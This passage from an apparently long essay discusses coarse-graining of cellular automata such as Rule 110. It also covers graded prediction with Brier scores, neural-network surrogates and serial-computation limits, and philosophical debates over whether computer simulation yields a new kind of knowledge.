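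The 16 resistant rules are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and their versions with left and right exchanged, black and white exchanged, or both. Rule 154 is in class 2, so a rule can be resistant without looking random. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that they had failed for lack of computing power rather than for a deeper reason, but they didn't know.

*An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (Song and Grochow, 2020) presents a much faster search for coarse-grainings. The program assigns colours to the block patterns one at a time and abandons a projection as soon as it breaks the coarse-graining condition. On a laptop, it covered every pair of elementary rules up to N = 7. Trying every projection at that size would take about 10²⁸ years at a millisecond each.

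The program found 56 new coarse-grainings, all with blocks of five or six cells and none with seven. Most lead to rules under which very little happens. In 32 of them, the coarse rule is Rule 0 or its counterpart Rule 255, which make the whole row one colour after one step. Another 12 lead to Rule 204, under which no cell ever changes colour. The remaining 12 lead to rules that flip every cell at each step, shift the whole row sideways, or make regions of one colour grow at a constant speed.

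Twenty rules still had no coarse version among the elementary rules at these sizes. They were the same 16 and Rules 37, 91, 164 and 218, which presumably need larger blocks. Song and Grochow left open how to prove that a rule has no coarse-graining at any block size.

Israeli and Goldenfeld expect almost every automaton to have a coarse-graining if the blocks are large enough. With blocks of seven cells, the table that gives a block's next state has about two million entries, all determined by the eight digits of the original rule. The table is therefore far from random, and its regularities make a valid projection more likely. With blocks of two, about a third of the elementary rules had a coarse-graining, compared with about one in 16 million four-colour automata chosen at random. They conclude that a simple rule "does not contain enough information to be complex at large scales". Their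 evidence supports the claim that coarse-grainings are common, but a rule with a short description can still be hard to predict, since eight digits are enough to make Rule 110 universal.

### Rule 110 and the block that never appears

Rule 110 matters most here because it is the only elementary rule proved universal. Israeli and Goldenfeld had already described its coarse-graining to Rule 0 in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004). They divided the row into blocks of five cells, then replaced each 01010 block with a black cell and each of the other 31 possible blocks with a white cell. This works because Rule 110 never produces 01010, so every coarse-grained cell is white after one coarse step.

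We can confirm this from the rule's table. The middle cell of 01010 is white, so the three cells above it must be 111, 100 or 000. If they are 100 or 000, the next cell to the right can be black only if the cells above it are 001. The cell after that then has 010 or 011 above it and turns black, but it must be white to match the block. If the three cells are 111, the same problem arises on the left.

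The resulting prediction is correct for every starting row at all times. It is also the same for every starting row, so it does not show how their futures differ. It only excludes one of the 32 patterns that each block could have. Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call the example trivial.

The 16 resistant rules cannot be coarse-grained even to Rule 0, whatever the block size. In each of them, changing one of the outer cells of a neighbourhood always changes the new state, whatever the other two cells are. (This property also makes it possible to run Rule 30 sideways.) A row that produces any given block can therefore be built by choosing its cells one after another from one end. This means that every block can appear at every step, which rules out a coarse-graining to Rule 0.

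Rule 110 has other coarse versions, which merge blocks whose differences have no effect in the long run. Merging removes one of 64 patterns for blocks of six cells, and 1,131 of 4,096 for blocks of twelve. But these versions preserve all the long-run behaviour of Rule 110, including its ability to compute, so they reduce the computation needed by only a constant factor.

Israeli and Goldenfeld also looked for less trivial examples among universal automata. Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik designed one with 14 states and some unused entries in its table. If those entries leave a cell unchanged, grouping the cells in pairs gives a four-state automaton in which nothing ever changes. It shows where three kinds of lasting structure are, which depends on the starting row, but leaves out everything more complicated. In another example, each cell holds a letter that follows Rule 110 and a digit that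 follows Rule 128. The digits are easy to predict, but they have no effect on the letters, so predicting them doesn't help predict the letters.

Rule 146 is a more natural case, although nobody has proved that it is irreducible. Its output looks random, but three adjacent black cells can come only from five adjacent black cells in the row above, so wide black regions shrink steadily. This is why its coarse version is Rule 128. From a random start, a given block of three cells is all black after 30 steps only if 63 particular cells all started black, and the chance of that is about one in 10¹⁹. After the first few steps, the coarse version therefore discards nearly everything that happens under Rule 146.

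Some writers draw much stronger conclusions from these results. Sornette and Osorio (2010), in *Prediction*, write that Rule 110 becomes "relatively simple and predictable" from the right coarse-grained perspective. They compare it with the air in an office, whose roughly 10²⁵ molecules nobody could track but whose pressure, volume and temperature obey the gas law pV = nRT. Sornette (2025), in *Mastering Uncertainty*, concludes that irreducibility "is not absolute" and reflects our failure to identify the relevant variables.

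The comparison with a gas is misleading. The gas law relates quantities that vary from room to room, so people can use it to calculate one from the others. Coarse-graining Rule 110 to Rule 0 gives no such relation. Better variables also can't make every question easy. If a starting row encodes a calculation whose answer will appear in one cell, the relevant variable is that cell's colour, and predicting it is P-complete.

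The gas law is also only approximate, whereas Israeli and Goldenfeld required their equation to hold exactly, because an automaton with a few discrete states has no small quantity to neglect. *Coarse Graining of Partitioned Cellular Automata* (2019) drops their method's requirement that the time step match the block size. *Renormalisation of Quantum Cellular Automata* (2024) finds the exact condition very restrictive for simple quantum automata and suggests approximate versions.

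### Prediction as a matter of degree

Tabatabaei Ghomi uses coarse-graining in a broader argument that irreducibility doesn't make a process unpredictable. He finds that each definition of irreducibility rules out prediction only if the prediction must meet an extreme demand. Undecidability rules out only a single method that works in all cases, and Zwirn's definition guarantees unpredictability only as time goes to infinity. If irreducibility means that an exact answer would take too long to compute, a good approximation may still be quick to find.

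Tabatabaei Ghomi illustrates the last point with the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route that visits each of n towns once and returns to the start. He cites an estimate that a computer made of all the atoms in the universe would need 10⁶² centuries for 100 towns, but good approximate routes are easy to find. The estimate assumes the computer tries every route. Better methods routinely find the shortest route for 100 towns, although no known method is fast for every map. The example therefore supports his point about cases at least as well as his point about precision.

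He then argues that no successful science meets such extreme demands. Predictions vary in accuracy, precision, certainty, how far ahead they reach and how many situations they cover. Even a textbook reaction depends partly on chance, because carbon dioxide and water molecules react only if they collide at the right angle and with enough energy. Instruments add noise, and ordinary computers store numbers to seven to sixteen decimal digits.

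Weather forecasters have long graded predictions. One of their measures is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950:

B = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that forecast i gives to outcome j. Eᵢⱼ is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). Tabatabaei Ghomi imagines four forecasters over ten days, all of which turn out rainy.

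| Forecaster | Days right | Stated confidence | Score on a right day | Score on a wrong day | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archangel | 10 | 100% | 0 | – | 0 |
| Cautious | 6 | 60% | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Bold | 6 | 90% | 0.02 | 1.62 | 0.66 |
| Demon | 0 | 100% | – | 2 | 2 |

For example, if Cautious gives rain a probability of 0.6 and sun 0.4, and it rains, she scores (0.6 − 1)² + (0.4 − 0)² = 0.32. Bold makes the same predictions but does worse because she is too confident.

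The scores also need a baseline. Someone who knew nothing and said "50%" every day would score 0.5, so Cautious is only slightly better than ignorance and Bold is worse. Since it rained on all ten days, someone who always said "rain" would match the Archangel's score. The prediction that Rule 110 will never produce 01010 gets a perfect score in the same way. Forecasters therefore measure skill, the improvement over a simple reference forecast such as the usual frequency of rain. The prediction about 01010 has no skill because the block never appears, so the reference forecast is already perfect.

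### A dilemma for Bedau and Huneman

Bedau and Huneman both rely on irreducibility to show that emergence does not depend on what people know. Tabatabaei Ghomi thinks this leaves them with a dilemma. If they mean that nobody can predict an emergent outcome perfectly, the same is true of every physical system, so everything in nature is emergent. If they accept a lower standard, irreducibility no longer guarantees that nobody can meet it, and the choice of standard is partly up to us. In his example of a pinball machine, irreducibility might prevent anyone from computing the ball's position exactly, in every game and for an unlimited time, but a "pinball genius" might still get it nearly right.

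The same dilemma applies to Huneman's account, even though Tabatabaei Ghomi reads it as also requiring stable regularities at a higher level. With that requirement, coarse-graining could explain how predictable behaviour arises from unpredictable parts, but the parts are guaranteed to be unpredictable only by the standard of perfect prediction. Tabatabaei Ghomi is more sympathetic to a version in which a phenomenon is more emergent the more coarse-graining it needs to become predictable, but he objects that nobody has a way to measure the amount of coarse-graining without making arbitrary choices.

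Bedau has a good reply to the first half of the dilemma. His definition concerns what someone can derive from a microdynamic and a complete list of external conditions, so measurement errors don't matter. A real pendulum departs slightly from the cosine formula, but within the model the formula gives the position to as many digits as anyone wants, with little computation. Nobody knows of a similar shortcut for the R pentomino. Requiring an exact derivation therefore does not make every system emergent. The drawback is that claims about emergence are then claims about models, and they apply to a real tornado only as far as the model is right.

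He can also answer the second half. The definition applies to one macrostate at a time, and the macrostate determines how precise the answer has to be. The exact number of live cells at step 1,000 is one macrostate, and whether there are more than 50 is another. The first may be weakly emergent even if the second is easy to derive. This reply keeps the definition from being arbitrary, but it means accepting Tabatabaei Ghomi's main point that useful forecasts of a system may be possible even when one of its macrostates is weakly emergent.

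Some questions have only yes-or-no answers, which cannot be made less precise, so their difficulty does not come from a demand for perfect precision. One example is whether a given cell of Rule 110 is black at a given step. Another is whether a starting state of a universal automaton will ever die out, which Israeli and Goldenfeld note is undecidable. No decidable coarse description can answer this second question correctly for every starting state, because it would solve the halting problem.

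A forecaster can still answer a yes-or-no question with a probability. Bedau reported that a fraction k of random Life patterns quickly produce a glider. A forecaster who always gives k as the probability will have an average Brier score of 2k(1 − k). If k were 0.9, the score would be 0.18, much better than Cautious's, even though the forecaster knows nothing about any particular pattern.

For other yes-or-no questions, we may not be able to forecast even slightly better than chance. Given a suitable starting row, Rule 110 can carry out the squarings in Rivest's time-lock puzzle. Suppose we ask whether the last binary digit of the result is 1. As far as anyone knows, a person who has neither the secret primes nor time for the squarings can only guess, and will score 0.5. This example depends on an unproved assumption about the puzzle, which irreducibility alone would not imply. So Tabatabaei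 Ghomi is right that an irreducible process may still be predictable by lower standards. But people have to find a good approximation for each kind of system, and for some systems there may be none.

### Surrogate models

Computers can be used to search for approximations. A *surrogate model* is a model that needs less computation, often a neural network, fitted to reproduce the results of a simulation or of observations.

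Weather services now use such models every day. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run one, called AIFS, alongside its physical model since February 2025. The centre trained it on decades of past weather, reconstructed from observations with the help of a physical model. AIFS takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and uses that prediction to go six hours further. A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps, while the physical model advances a few minutes at a time and needs more than a thousand. According to the centre, AIFS uses a small fraction of the energy the physical model does and performs better on many standard measures of forecast skill.

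AIFS still computes a forecast step by step, but its steps are much longer than those of a physical simulation. This is possible because a forecast only has to be close to the real weather. AIFS also depends on physical simulation for its training data and its estimate of the current state of the atmosphere.

Cellular automata are a stricter test for a surrogate, because every cell is either right or wrong. Learning the microdynamic is the easy part. *A Local Approach to Forward Model Learning* (Lucas, Dockhorn and colleagues, 2019) trained models to predict each cell in the Game of Life from its present state and its eight neighbours. There are only 2⁹ = 512 such neighbourhoods, and a table, a decision tree or a neural network could learn the rule perfectly from a few transitions of a whole grid. Networks trained to predict the entire grid at once did much less well. The paper also turned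 Life into a game in which a player tries to preserve life or extinguish it. Play was good even with models that made significant errors, so a surrogate can be good enough for a purpose without being correct.

A network can sometimes learn parts of a rule that its training data leave out. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) uses transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. The experimenters hid the correct output for some neighbourhoods during training. Wrong guesses about these cells lead to errors in visible cells two steps later, and the network can learn from those errors. The rules include 30 and 106, which both resist coarse-graining. But a network that has learned the rule this way has only learned to simulate the process and has not found a way to skip steps.

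Predicting several steps at once is harder. *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life* (2020) describes a network with three layers and 25 weights (adjustable numbers) that can compute one step of Life exactly. So few weights are enough because a cell's next state depends only on a single total, which is twice its number of live neighbours, plus 1 if the cell itself is live. The cell will be live at the next step exactly when this total is 5, 6 or 7. One unit can measure how far the total exceeds 4, and another how far it exceeds 7. The first amount minus four times the second is positive only when the total is 5, 6 or 7. Stacking copies of this network gives a network that computes n steps with 2n + 1 layers and 23n + 2 weights.

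Such a network exists for every n, but training rarely finds it. In *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024), networks of minimal size learned one or two steps of Life, but none learned three or more, whatever the initial weights, training method and settings. The design of the units, rather than Life itself, may cause part of the difficulty. *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics with the Right Activation Function* (2026) finds even one step much easier to learn with a different *activation function*, the formula that turns a unit's input into its output. The usual functions rise steadily, whereas a cell in Life is live at the next step only if its number of live neighbours is neither too low nor too high.

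Larger networks have similar trouble with elementary automata. The transformers in *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers* (2024) learned to predict the next row accurately, but did worse when predicting several steps ahead without producing the rows in between. Extra layers helped. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), a network sees, for instance, ten successive rows from a hidden rule and has to predict the row k steps later. The test rules differ from the training rules, so the network cannot succeed by memorizing them.

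### Serial processes and networks of fixed depth

There is a theoretical reason to expect this pattern. Each layer of a network is one round of computation, in which many simple units work at the same time. To produce row 1,000 directly, a ten-layer network must fit the work of a thousand steps into ten rounds.

An extremely wide neural network could predict an elementary cellular automaton without simulating each step. A cell's state at step n depends on 2n + 1 starting cells, so a table with 2²ⁿ⁺¹ entries gives the answer in a single lookup. The table has 2,048 entries for five steps and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ for 50 steps. A network that memorized it would need a similar number of units.

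In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that progress on many important tasks requires more steps in sequence, and that wider networks and more processors are not enough. They call a problem *parallel* if a network whose width is polynomial in N, the size of the input, can solve it with a number of layers that grows no faster than some power of log N. They call all other problems *inherently serial*.

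The problems that can be solved efficiently in parallel are those in NC, the class discussed earlier with Rule 110. A network with fixed depth, polynomial width and fixed numerical precision can solve only some of them. Ordinary transformers are such networks when they answer in one pass. Since predicting Rule 110 is P-complete, no such network can predict it for every starting row and any number of steps, unless P = NC.

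Liu and colleagues state some of this too strongly. They write that these networks are "provably incapable" of solving serial problems in general, but the proof assumes that P is larger than NC. They also say that finding the value of a cell in row N of Rule 110 requires simulating every step in sequence. P-completeness does not imply that, because it allows smaller speedups, such as a network with about √N layers.

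Some automata that look disorderly can be predicted without computing every step in sequence. Rule 90 has a shortcut that a neural network of fixed depth and moderate width can apply for any number of steps, although training might not find the right weights.

Networks can get round the limit on depth by running more than once. A recurrent network feeds its results back into itself, and a language model can generate intermediate steps and use them as input. A diffusion model also runs its network many times, removing a little noise at each step to produce an image or other output, but Liu and colleagues prove that this does not get round the limit if the network has fixed depth.

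A network that produces every row in turn is simulating the automaton, and it must do so very accurately. If it gets a whole row right 99.9% of the time, and errors are independent, it has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake. One wrong cell can affect a region that widens with every step. The weather model also feeds its predictions back into itself, but small errors do not spoil a forecast that only has to be approximately right for ten days.

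Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their hypothesis concerns the hardest cases, and that a parallel method might solve most cases that occur in practice or give an acceptable approximation. They recommend replacing a serial problem with a coarser one where that is still useful. Some yes-or-no questions are much easier than the full problem. For example, a computer can determine in polynomial time whether a number is prime, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for factoring a composite number on an ordinary computer.

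## Whether knowledge by simulation is a new epistemic category

Some questions about the Game of Life and Rule 110 have exact answers that nobody knows how to find without running the process. Philosophers disagree about whether finding an answer this way produces a new kind of knowledge or is just a longer calculation than usual.

A person with squared paper can work out the first 20 steps of the R pentomino in an afternoon, and a computer can run all 1,103 in a fraction of a second. The person knows the pattern at step 20 by calculating it. Does someone who reads the computer's output know the pattern at step 1,103 in some other way?

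Philosophers often classify ways of knowing by what justifies the belief. Someone who sees a glider on a screen relies on perception, someone who reads about one relies on testimony, and someone who proves a theorem relies on reasoning. A proof with a thousand steps takes longer to follow than one with ten, but reasoning justifies both conclusions. So simulation is a new category only if its results have a new kind of justification, which greater length alone does not provide.

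### Broad's archangel

In *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), Broad imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical skill who could also perceive the structure of atoms. If chemistry were entirely mechanical, the archangel could deduce that nitrogen and hydrogen form ammonia, that ammonia dissolves easily in water, and what it does to the lining of the nose and the nerves behind it. But Broad thought the archangel could not deduce what ammonia smells like, and would have to smell it or hear about the smell from someone who had.

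*What is Emergence?* (Keydel, 2013) quotes Broad's general definition, which also rules out any deduction from the parts. More skill would not help the archangel, because on Broad's view he could learn the law connecting the whole to its parts only by observing the whole.

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued in 1948 that this idea is empty unless we specify what counts as a property of the parts. If we count hydrogen's property of forming a transparent liquid when it combines with oxygen in the right way, the transparency of water follows trivially from the properties of its parts, and the same argument works for any whole. They therefore defined emergence relative to a theory T, a way of dividing the object into parts, and a list G of attributes. A characteristic of the object is emergent if we cannot use T to deduce it from the parts' attributes in G. As Keydel points out, emergence in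 this sense only marks the limits of current theories, and better theories should leave less of it.

Bedau's criterion, "derivable, but only by simulation", falls between these views. The archangel could deduce the fate of the R pentomino, so it is not emergent in Broad's sense. It is also not emergent in Hempel and Oppenheim's sense relative to the rule of Life, because it follows logically from the rule and the five starting cells. Their definition treats a million-step deduction the same as a two-step one. They would call the outcome emergent only relative to an incomplete theory, such as one that covered the births of cells but not their deaths.

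| Account | Could someone with full knowledge of the parts and unlimited skill derive the property? | What would show that it is not emergent? |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | No | A deduction from the parts |
| Hempel and Oppenheim | Yes, given a good enough theory | A better theory |
| Bedau | Yes, but only by simulation | A shortcut |

Neither older account covers the length of a derivation. Whether length would matter to the archangel depends on what "unlimited skill" means. If he can complete any number of steps at once, he never needs a shortcut, and all of Life's outcomes are equally easy for him to derive. If he must take the steps one at a time, he is in the same position as Bedau's Laplacean calculator.

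### The case for novelty

The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued in his book *Extending Ourselves* (2004) that computer simulation requires a new theory of knowledge. His paper *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009) defends the claim against critics. Nearly all earlier theories of knowledge, from Locke and Hume onwards, were about what people can find out with their own senses and reasoning. He writes that computational science uses methods that "push humans away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise". Machines are now the best authority in a growing number of fields, so people have to judge methods that exceed their own abilities.

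He makes this precise with two definitions:

- A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person X at time t if X does not know, at t, all the epistemically relevant elements of the process.
- It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

Which steps count as relevant depends on the person, since one mathematician may need a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to mention. But Humphreys thinks most simulations have far too many relevant steps for any person or group to examine. At one update a second, a person would need decades to go through what a fast computer does in one second. He dates the change to the mid-1940s, when researchers first ran such calculations on electronic computers. Before then, nobody could automate the steps from a theory to its results so thoroughly that people could not inspect them.

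Humphreys connects opacity to weak emergence through agent-based models, in which large-scale features appear only when somebody runs the model. He adds that people often need new concepts to describe these features, and quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who asked how anyone would find turbulence or temperature in a "mountain of computer tape" recording the path of every molecule in a glass of water. The same problem arises on a smaller scale in Life, whose rule refers only to cells. People had to notice gliders before they could ask how many the R pentomino releases. This difficulty predates simulation, since a naturalist with a new microscope also has to find concepts for what she sees.

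Opacity is also different from irreducibility. Opacity depends on how long a computation is and who has to follow it, while irreducibility depends on whether a shorter one exists. Simulating Rule 90 for a million steps from a single black cell takes about a trillion updates, which nobody could examine, yet Lucas's theorem gives the result in a few lines. A person can follow the first 20 steps of the R pentomino on squared paper, although nobody knows a shortcut for them. If a process is both long and irreducible, no mathematical discovery could make its result easy to follow.

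### The case against novelty

Frigg and Reiss, in *The Philosophy of Simulation*, agree that simulation is an important addition to science but find few if any new philosophical problems in it. They divide the question of whether to trust a simulation into two. The first is whether the computer's results are close to the true solutions of the equations, which they regard as a matter for mathematicians. The second is whether the equations describe the real system well enough, which is a serious philosophical problem but applies equally to models that people solve with pencil and paper.

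Frigg and Reiss illustrate this with a double pendulum, which has a joint partway along its arm. The equations have an exact solution if the joint is locked, but scientists have to compute the motion numerically if it swings freely. The symbols in the equations still stand for the same angles and positions. If a mathematician discovered a new class of functions that solved the free pendulum, it would be an important advance, but they see no reason why it should change anyone's view of how the model relates to the world.

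Humphreys replies that something would change, because the route from the model to its results would no longer be opaque. He also argues that a mathematical problem can be a philosophical one, since Gödel's theorems and non-Euclidean geometry both had consequences for philosophy. He objects to another of their thought experiments, in which a future computer calculates every state instantly. He considers this a fantasy that leaves out the limits that make simulation interesting.

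His reply about the pendulum is right only if the new solution is short enough to use. In 1912 the Finnish mathematician Karl Sundman found an exact solution, an infinite series, for the motion of three bodies under gravity. A later estimate found that getting a useful position from it would require adding about 10^8,000,000 terms. Nobody could follow a calculation that long, and astronomers still compute such orbits step by step.

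Frigg and Reiss also concede that simulation brings a new problem to modelling. When a model with an exact solution gives a wrong prediction, scientists can blame the model's assumptions, unless there is a mistake in the algebra. When a simulation fails, the fault may be in the assumptions, the computation or both. Even a correct result may come from two errors that cancel. The philosopher Eric Winsberg argues that scientists cannot test the assumptions and the computation separately in practice, because they judge the whole package by comparing its results with known facts. Frigg and Reiss classify this problem as a case of an older one. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that a failed test shows that something is wrong with a set of assumptions, but not which one is at fault.

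The disagreement depends partly on how broadly one describes a problem, since almost any problem about knowledge has a precedent if described broadly enough. Duhem's problem also has little to do with irreducibility. It arises for weather models because they approximate continuous equations and are meant to describe a real atmosphere. The Game of Life can be computed exactly and need not describe anything else, so the problem arises only from faulty programs or machines. A long run of Life is still opaque, so it tests Humphreys's claim better than a weather model does.

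### Proofs that nobody can read

Mathematicians had a similar dispute over computer-assisted proof. It concerned *a priori* knowledge, which, unlike empirical knowledge, does not depend on experience for its justification. People traditionally considered mathematics the clearest example.

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map on a plane so that neighbouring regions always differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They showed that if some maps needed a fifth colour, the smallest of them would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. They then used a computer to check that none of these arrangements can occur in such a map. If one did, a mathematician could replace it with something smaller, colour the smaller map with four colours, and use this to colour the original with four colours too. The checks took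 more than a thousand hours of computer time, and nobody could repeat them all by hand.

Tymoczko (1986), in a paper first published in 1979, argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem had changed what mathematicians count as knowledge. A mathematician can survey every step of a traditional proof, but nobody has surveyed every step of this one. People believe the theorem partly because a computer reported that all the arrangements passed, which is good evidence only if the machine and its program worked correctly. Whether they did is an empirical matter, so Tymoczko concluded that our knowledge of the theorem is empirical too.

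The philosopher Tyler Burge replied in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). He distinguishes experience that justifies a belief from experience that only gives someone access to it. A mathematician needs eyesight to read a proof and memory to retain its earlier lines, but the proof has no premise about her eyes or her memory. Burge holds that people are entitled to accept an intelligible message from an apparently rational source unless they have reason to doubt it, and that the source can be a computer. If so, the printout may give a mathematician access to the result without making her knowledge of it empirical.

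Burge's reply works best when nobody has a reason for doubt. Once someone suspects a programming error, mathematicians have to test the program or run it on another machine, and the results are empirical evidence. However, traditional proofs can need checking too, even when readers can survey them. Alfred Kempe published a short proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and eleven years passed before Percy Heawood found the mistake in it.

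Computers have also made the checking more reliable. In 2005 computer scientists verified the entire four-colour proof with Coq, a program that tests every inference against a small set of logical rules. People now have to trust Coq's checker and the machine it runs on instead of Appel and Haken's programs. Secco and Pereira (2017) connect the dispute to Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments, and argue that the distinction dissolves some of the supposed problems.

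The same choice arises for Life. The R pentomino settles down after 1,103 steps. This is a mathematical truth, and someone who worked through every step on paper would know it a priori if anyone can. Someone who watched it on a screen would also know it a priori if Burge is right, but empirically if Tymoczko is right. Neither view requires a third category beside a priori and empirical knowledge. A simulation of a real storm is a simpler case. Even if every step of the computation is mathematical, the forecast depends on measurements of the atmosphere, so our knowledge of the storm is empirical.

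### Inference or experiment

Someone running a simulation often acts like an experimenter, setting up a starting state, waiting, and recording what happens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science*, philosophers have alternated for decades between treating simulation as an extension of modelling and comparing it to experiment.

Beisbart and Norton (2012), in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments*, argue that a simulation could give us knowledge of the world in only two ways, by discovery or by inference. Discovery requires contact with the thing one wants to know about. Inference transforms what one already knows, by steps that preserve truth or at least its probability. Beisbart and Norton think simulation is always inference, and that it differs from a derivation on paper only in degree, because its steps are simpler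 and more numerous.

They test this on the hardest case for their view, simulations that use random numbers. These are called Monte Carlo simulations after the casino. Suppose we want the average value of √(1 − x²) for x between 0 and 1. The exact answer is π/4, or about 0.785398. We can estimate it by choosing many values of x at random and averaging the results:

| Random numbers used | Estimate in one run |
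|---|---|
| 100 | 0.816315 |
| 1,000 | 0.795922 |
| 10,000 | 0.785052 |

Nobody knows each random number in advance, but scientists who use a roulette wheel to produce the numbers are not trying to learn about roulette. They need only assume that the numbers are evenly spread, and a Geiger counter or an ordinary computer program would do just as well. By contrast, Robert Millikan's measurement of the charge of the electron depended on how his oil drops behaved. Beisbart and Norton therefore rewrite the simulation as an argument. Its premises are that the numbers are evenly spread, that their average comes to 0.785052, and that the average of a large, evenly spread set is very probably close to the true value. The conclusion is that π/4 is very probably about 0.785052.

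They also reply to Humphreys that an argument is a sequence of propositions that follows the rules of logic, and that no human needs to be able to grasp all of it. Their example is Thomas Hales's proof of the densest way to pack spheres, for which a computer solved about 100,000 optimization problems. Twelve referees studied the proof for four years and could not confirm that every part was correct.

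If a simulation is only an argument, its conclusion must already be implicit in its assumptions. In *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?*, Beisbart (2012) holds that simulations can still teach scientists something new. Someone can know the rule of Life and the five cells of the R pentomino without knowing what will happen at step 1,103. Beisbart also appeals to the hypothesis that tools can be parts of a person's mind. If that is right, someone who runs the program carries out the argument herself.

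*Why computer simulations are not inferences* accepts that simulations respect the logic of valid arguments, but denies that scientists use or learn from them in the way they use or learn from arguments. It calls simulations surrogate experiments, in which people knowingly experiment on the wrong kind of object.

One way to test these views is to ask how people respond to an unexpected result. If an oil drop had carried a third of the expected charge, Millikan might have had to revise his theory. If a computer showed a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours staying dead, people would look for a fault in the program or the machine rather than revise the rule of Life. This favours Beisbart and Norton, because the rule determines what counts as a correct run. Surprise alone would not distinguish experiments from simulations, and *Experiments, Simulations, and Epistemic Privilege* (2022)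 denies that experiments in general can surprise us in a way that simulations cannot.

Beisbart and Norton make a strong case that the process of simulation is an inference, but their case does not establish that the person using the simulation knows the result by inference. The steps inside the computer may form a valid argument, but she has not gone through them. Unless the computer counts as part of her mind, she believes the result because she trusts the machine to have taken the steps correctly. Her position is more like that of someone who accepts a theorem on a mathematician's word.

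### Whether simulation is prediction

In *Chaos, Prediction, and Laplacean Determinism* (1989), the philosopher Mark Stone raised the further question of whether going through every step of a process counts as predicting it. It can seem more like watching the process happen. Humphreys distinguishes prediction from deduction by time. A prediction has to be ready before the event, so a weather model that takes longer to run than the weather takes to arrive is useless for forecasting, however accurate it is.

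By this test, people were predicting by step-by-step calculation long before electronic computers. In 1758 Alexis Clairaut, Jérôme Lalande and Nicole-Reine Lepaute spent months calculating how Jupiter and Saturn had altered the path of Halley's comet, one stretch of its orbit after another. In November Clairaut announced that the comet would pass closest to the sun around the middle of the following April. It did so on 13 March, about a month earlier than he had calculated, but his result was still plainly a prediction.

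Life is less clear because the cells in the computer's memory are themselves a Life grid, not an imitation of some other system. The first time anyone runs a pattern, there is no later event for the run to predict, and "watching" describes quite well what people are doing. If they then start the same pattern on a slower machine, the first run predicts the second. The computation is the same, and only its timing relative to another event has changed. Whether a simulation is a prediction therefore does not affect what justifies believing its result.

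### In the world or in the observer

Even if simulation gives people no new kind of knowledge, the need for it might reveal something about the world. Bedau insisted in 1997 that this need does not come from the present state of our knowledge or from "some specifically human limitation".

In *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, Bedau considers three reasons for thinking that weak emergence exists only in the mind. Some people hold that emergence exists in the world only if wholes have irreducible powers over their parts. Others suspect that we call something emergent only because we don't yet know a simpler explanation. The third worry is that "complex" means complex for human beings. Bedau answers that weak emergence is a distinctive kind of pattern in the causal connections among a system's parts, which exist whether or not anyone studies them. The reasoners he has in mind can be far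 more capable than people, but they have no "magical abilities", such as infinite storage.

The restriction to finite reasoners matters because a reasoner with infinite storage could keep a table of every starting pattern and its outcome, and would never need to simulate anything. So weak emergence is relative to a class of reasoners, but a very wide one that includes every possible computer. Weak emergence doesn't depend on human psychology, as it would if "emergent" meant "surprising".

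The philosopher Jessica Wilson objects that none of this makes weak emergence more than *epistemic*, a matter of what can be known. She argued in 2013 and 2019 that a macrostate may be derivable only by simulation and still be nothing over and above the states of the parts. Metaphysical emergence would require some independence from the parts, either in what the macrostate is or in what it causes. Bedau had pointed out that these systems typically contain large-scale patterns, but Wilson replies that a pattern need not have this independence.

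The digits of π illustrate her point. Finding the billionth digit may take a great deal of work, and how much it takes is an objective matter, but nobody would conclude from this that the digit exists apart from π.

Nora Berenstain defends a metaphysical reading in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*. She first specifies which patterns are real. Daniel Dennett had proposed that a pattern is real if some description of it is shorter than a *bitmap*, a list of the state of every cell. But he let the choice between rival descriptions depend on people's purposes. James Ladyman and Don Ross tried to remove this dependence by also requiring that a real pattern extend to unobserved cases and capture something that would be lost without it. For instance, an analyst can draw many curves through past share prices, but only a curve that also fits future prices would qualify.

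Her second step is to distinguish limits on human knowledge from limits that hold for every possible knower. Georg Cantor's proof that nobody can pair off the whole numbers with the real numbers shows a fact about numbers, not a weakness of human minds. Berenstain also borrows a comparison from the philosopher Alan Baker. Mathematicians define an irrational number as one that cannot be expressed as a ratio of two whole numbers, but nobody thinks the definition is about our powers of expression. She concludes that limits on computation are likewise features of the world.

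The comparison with Cantor has a weakness, because Cantor had a proof and Bedau has none for the R pentomino. The argument therefore shows how weak emergence could be an objective feature of the world, but it does not establish that a given macrostate is weakly emergent.

Her measure of compressibility also depends on the choice of computer. She uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, and treats it as independent of the computer, but the shortest programs for two computers can differ in length by up to a fixed amount. This difference hardly matters for a very long description, but it can decide whether a small grid counts as compressible. One of her examples is a grid of 144 cells, 28 of them black. She says that listing the black cells takes 29 bits, but specifying one cell out of 144 takes eight bits, so the list needs 224 bits, more than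 the 144-bit bitmap. A more efficient code could still describe the grid in roughly 100 bits, so it is compressible, though much less than she says.

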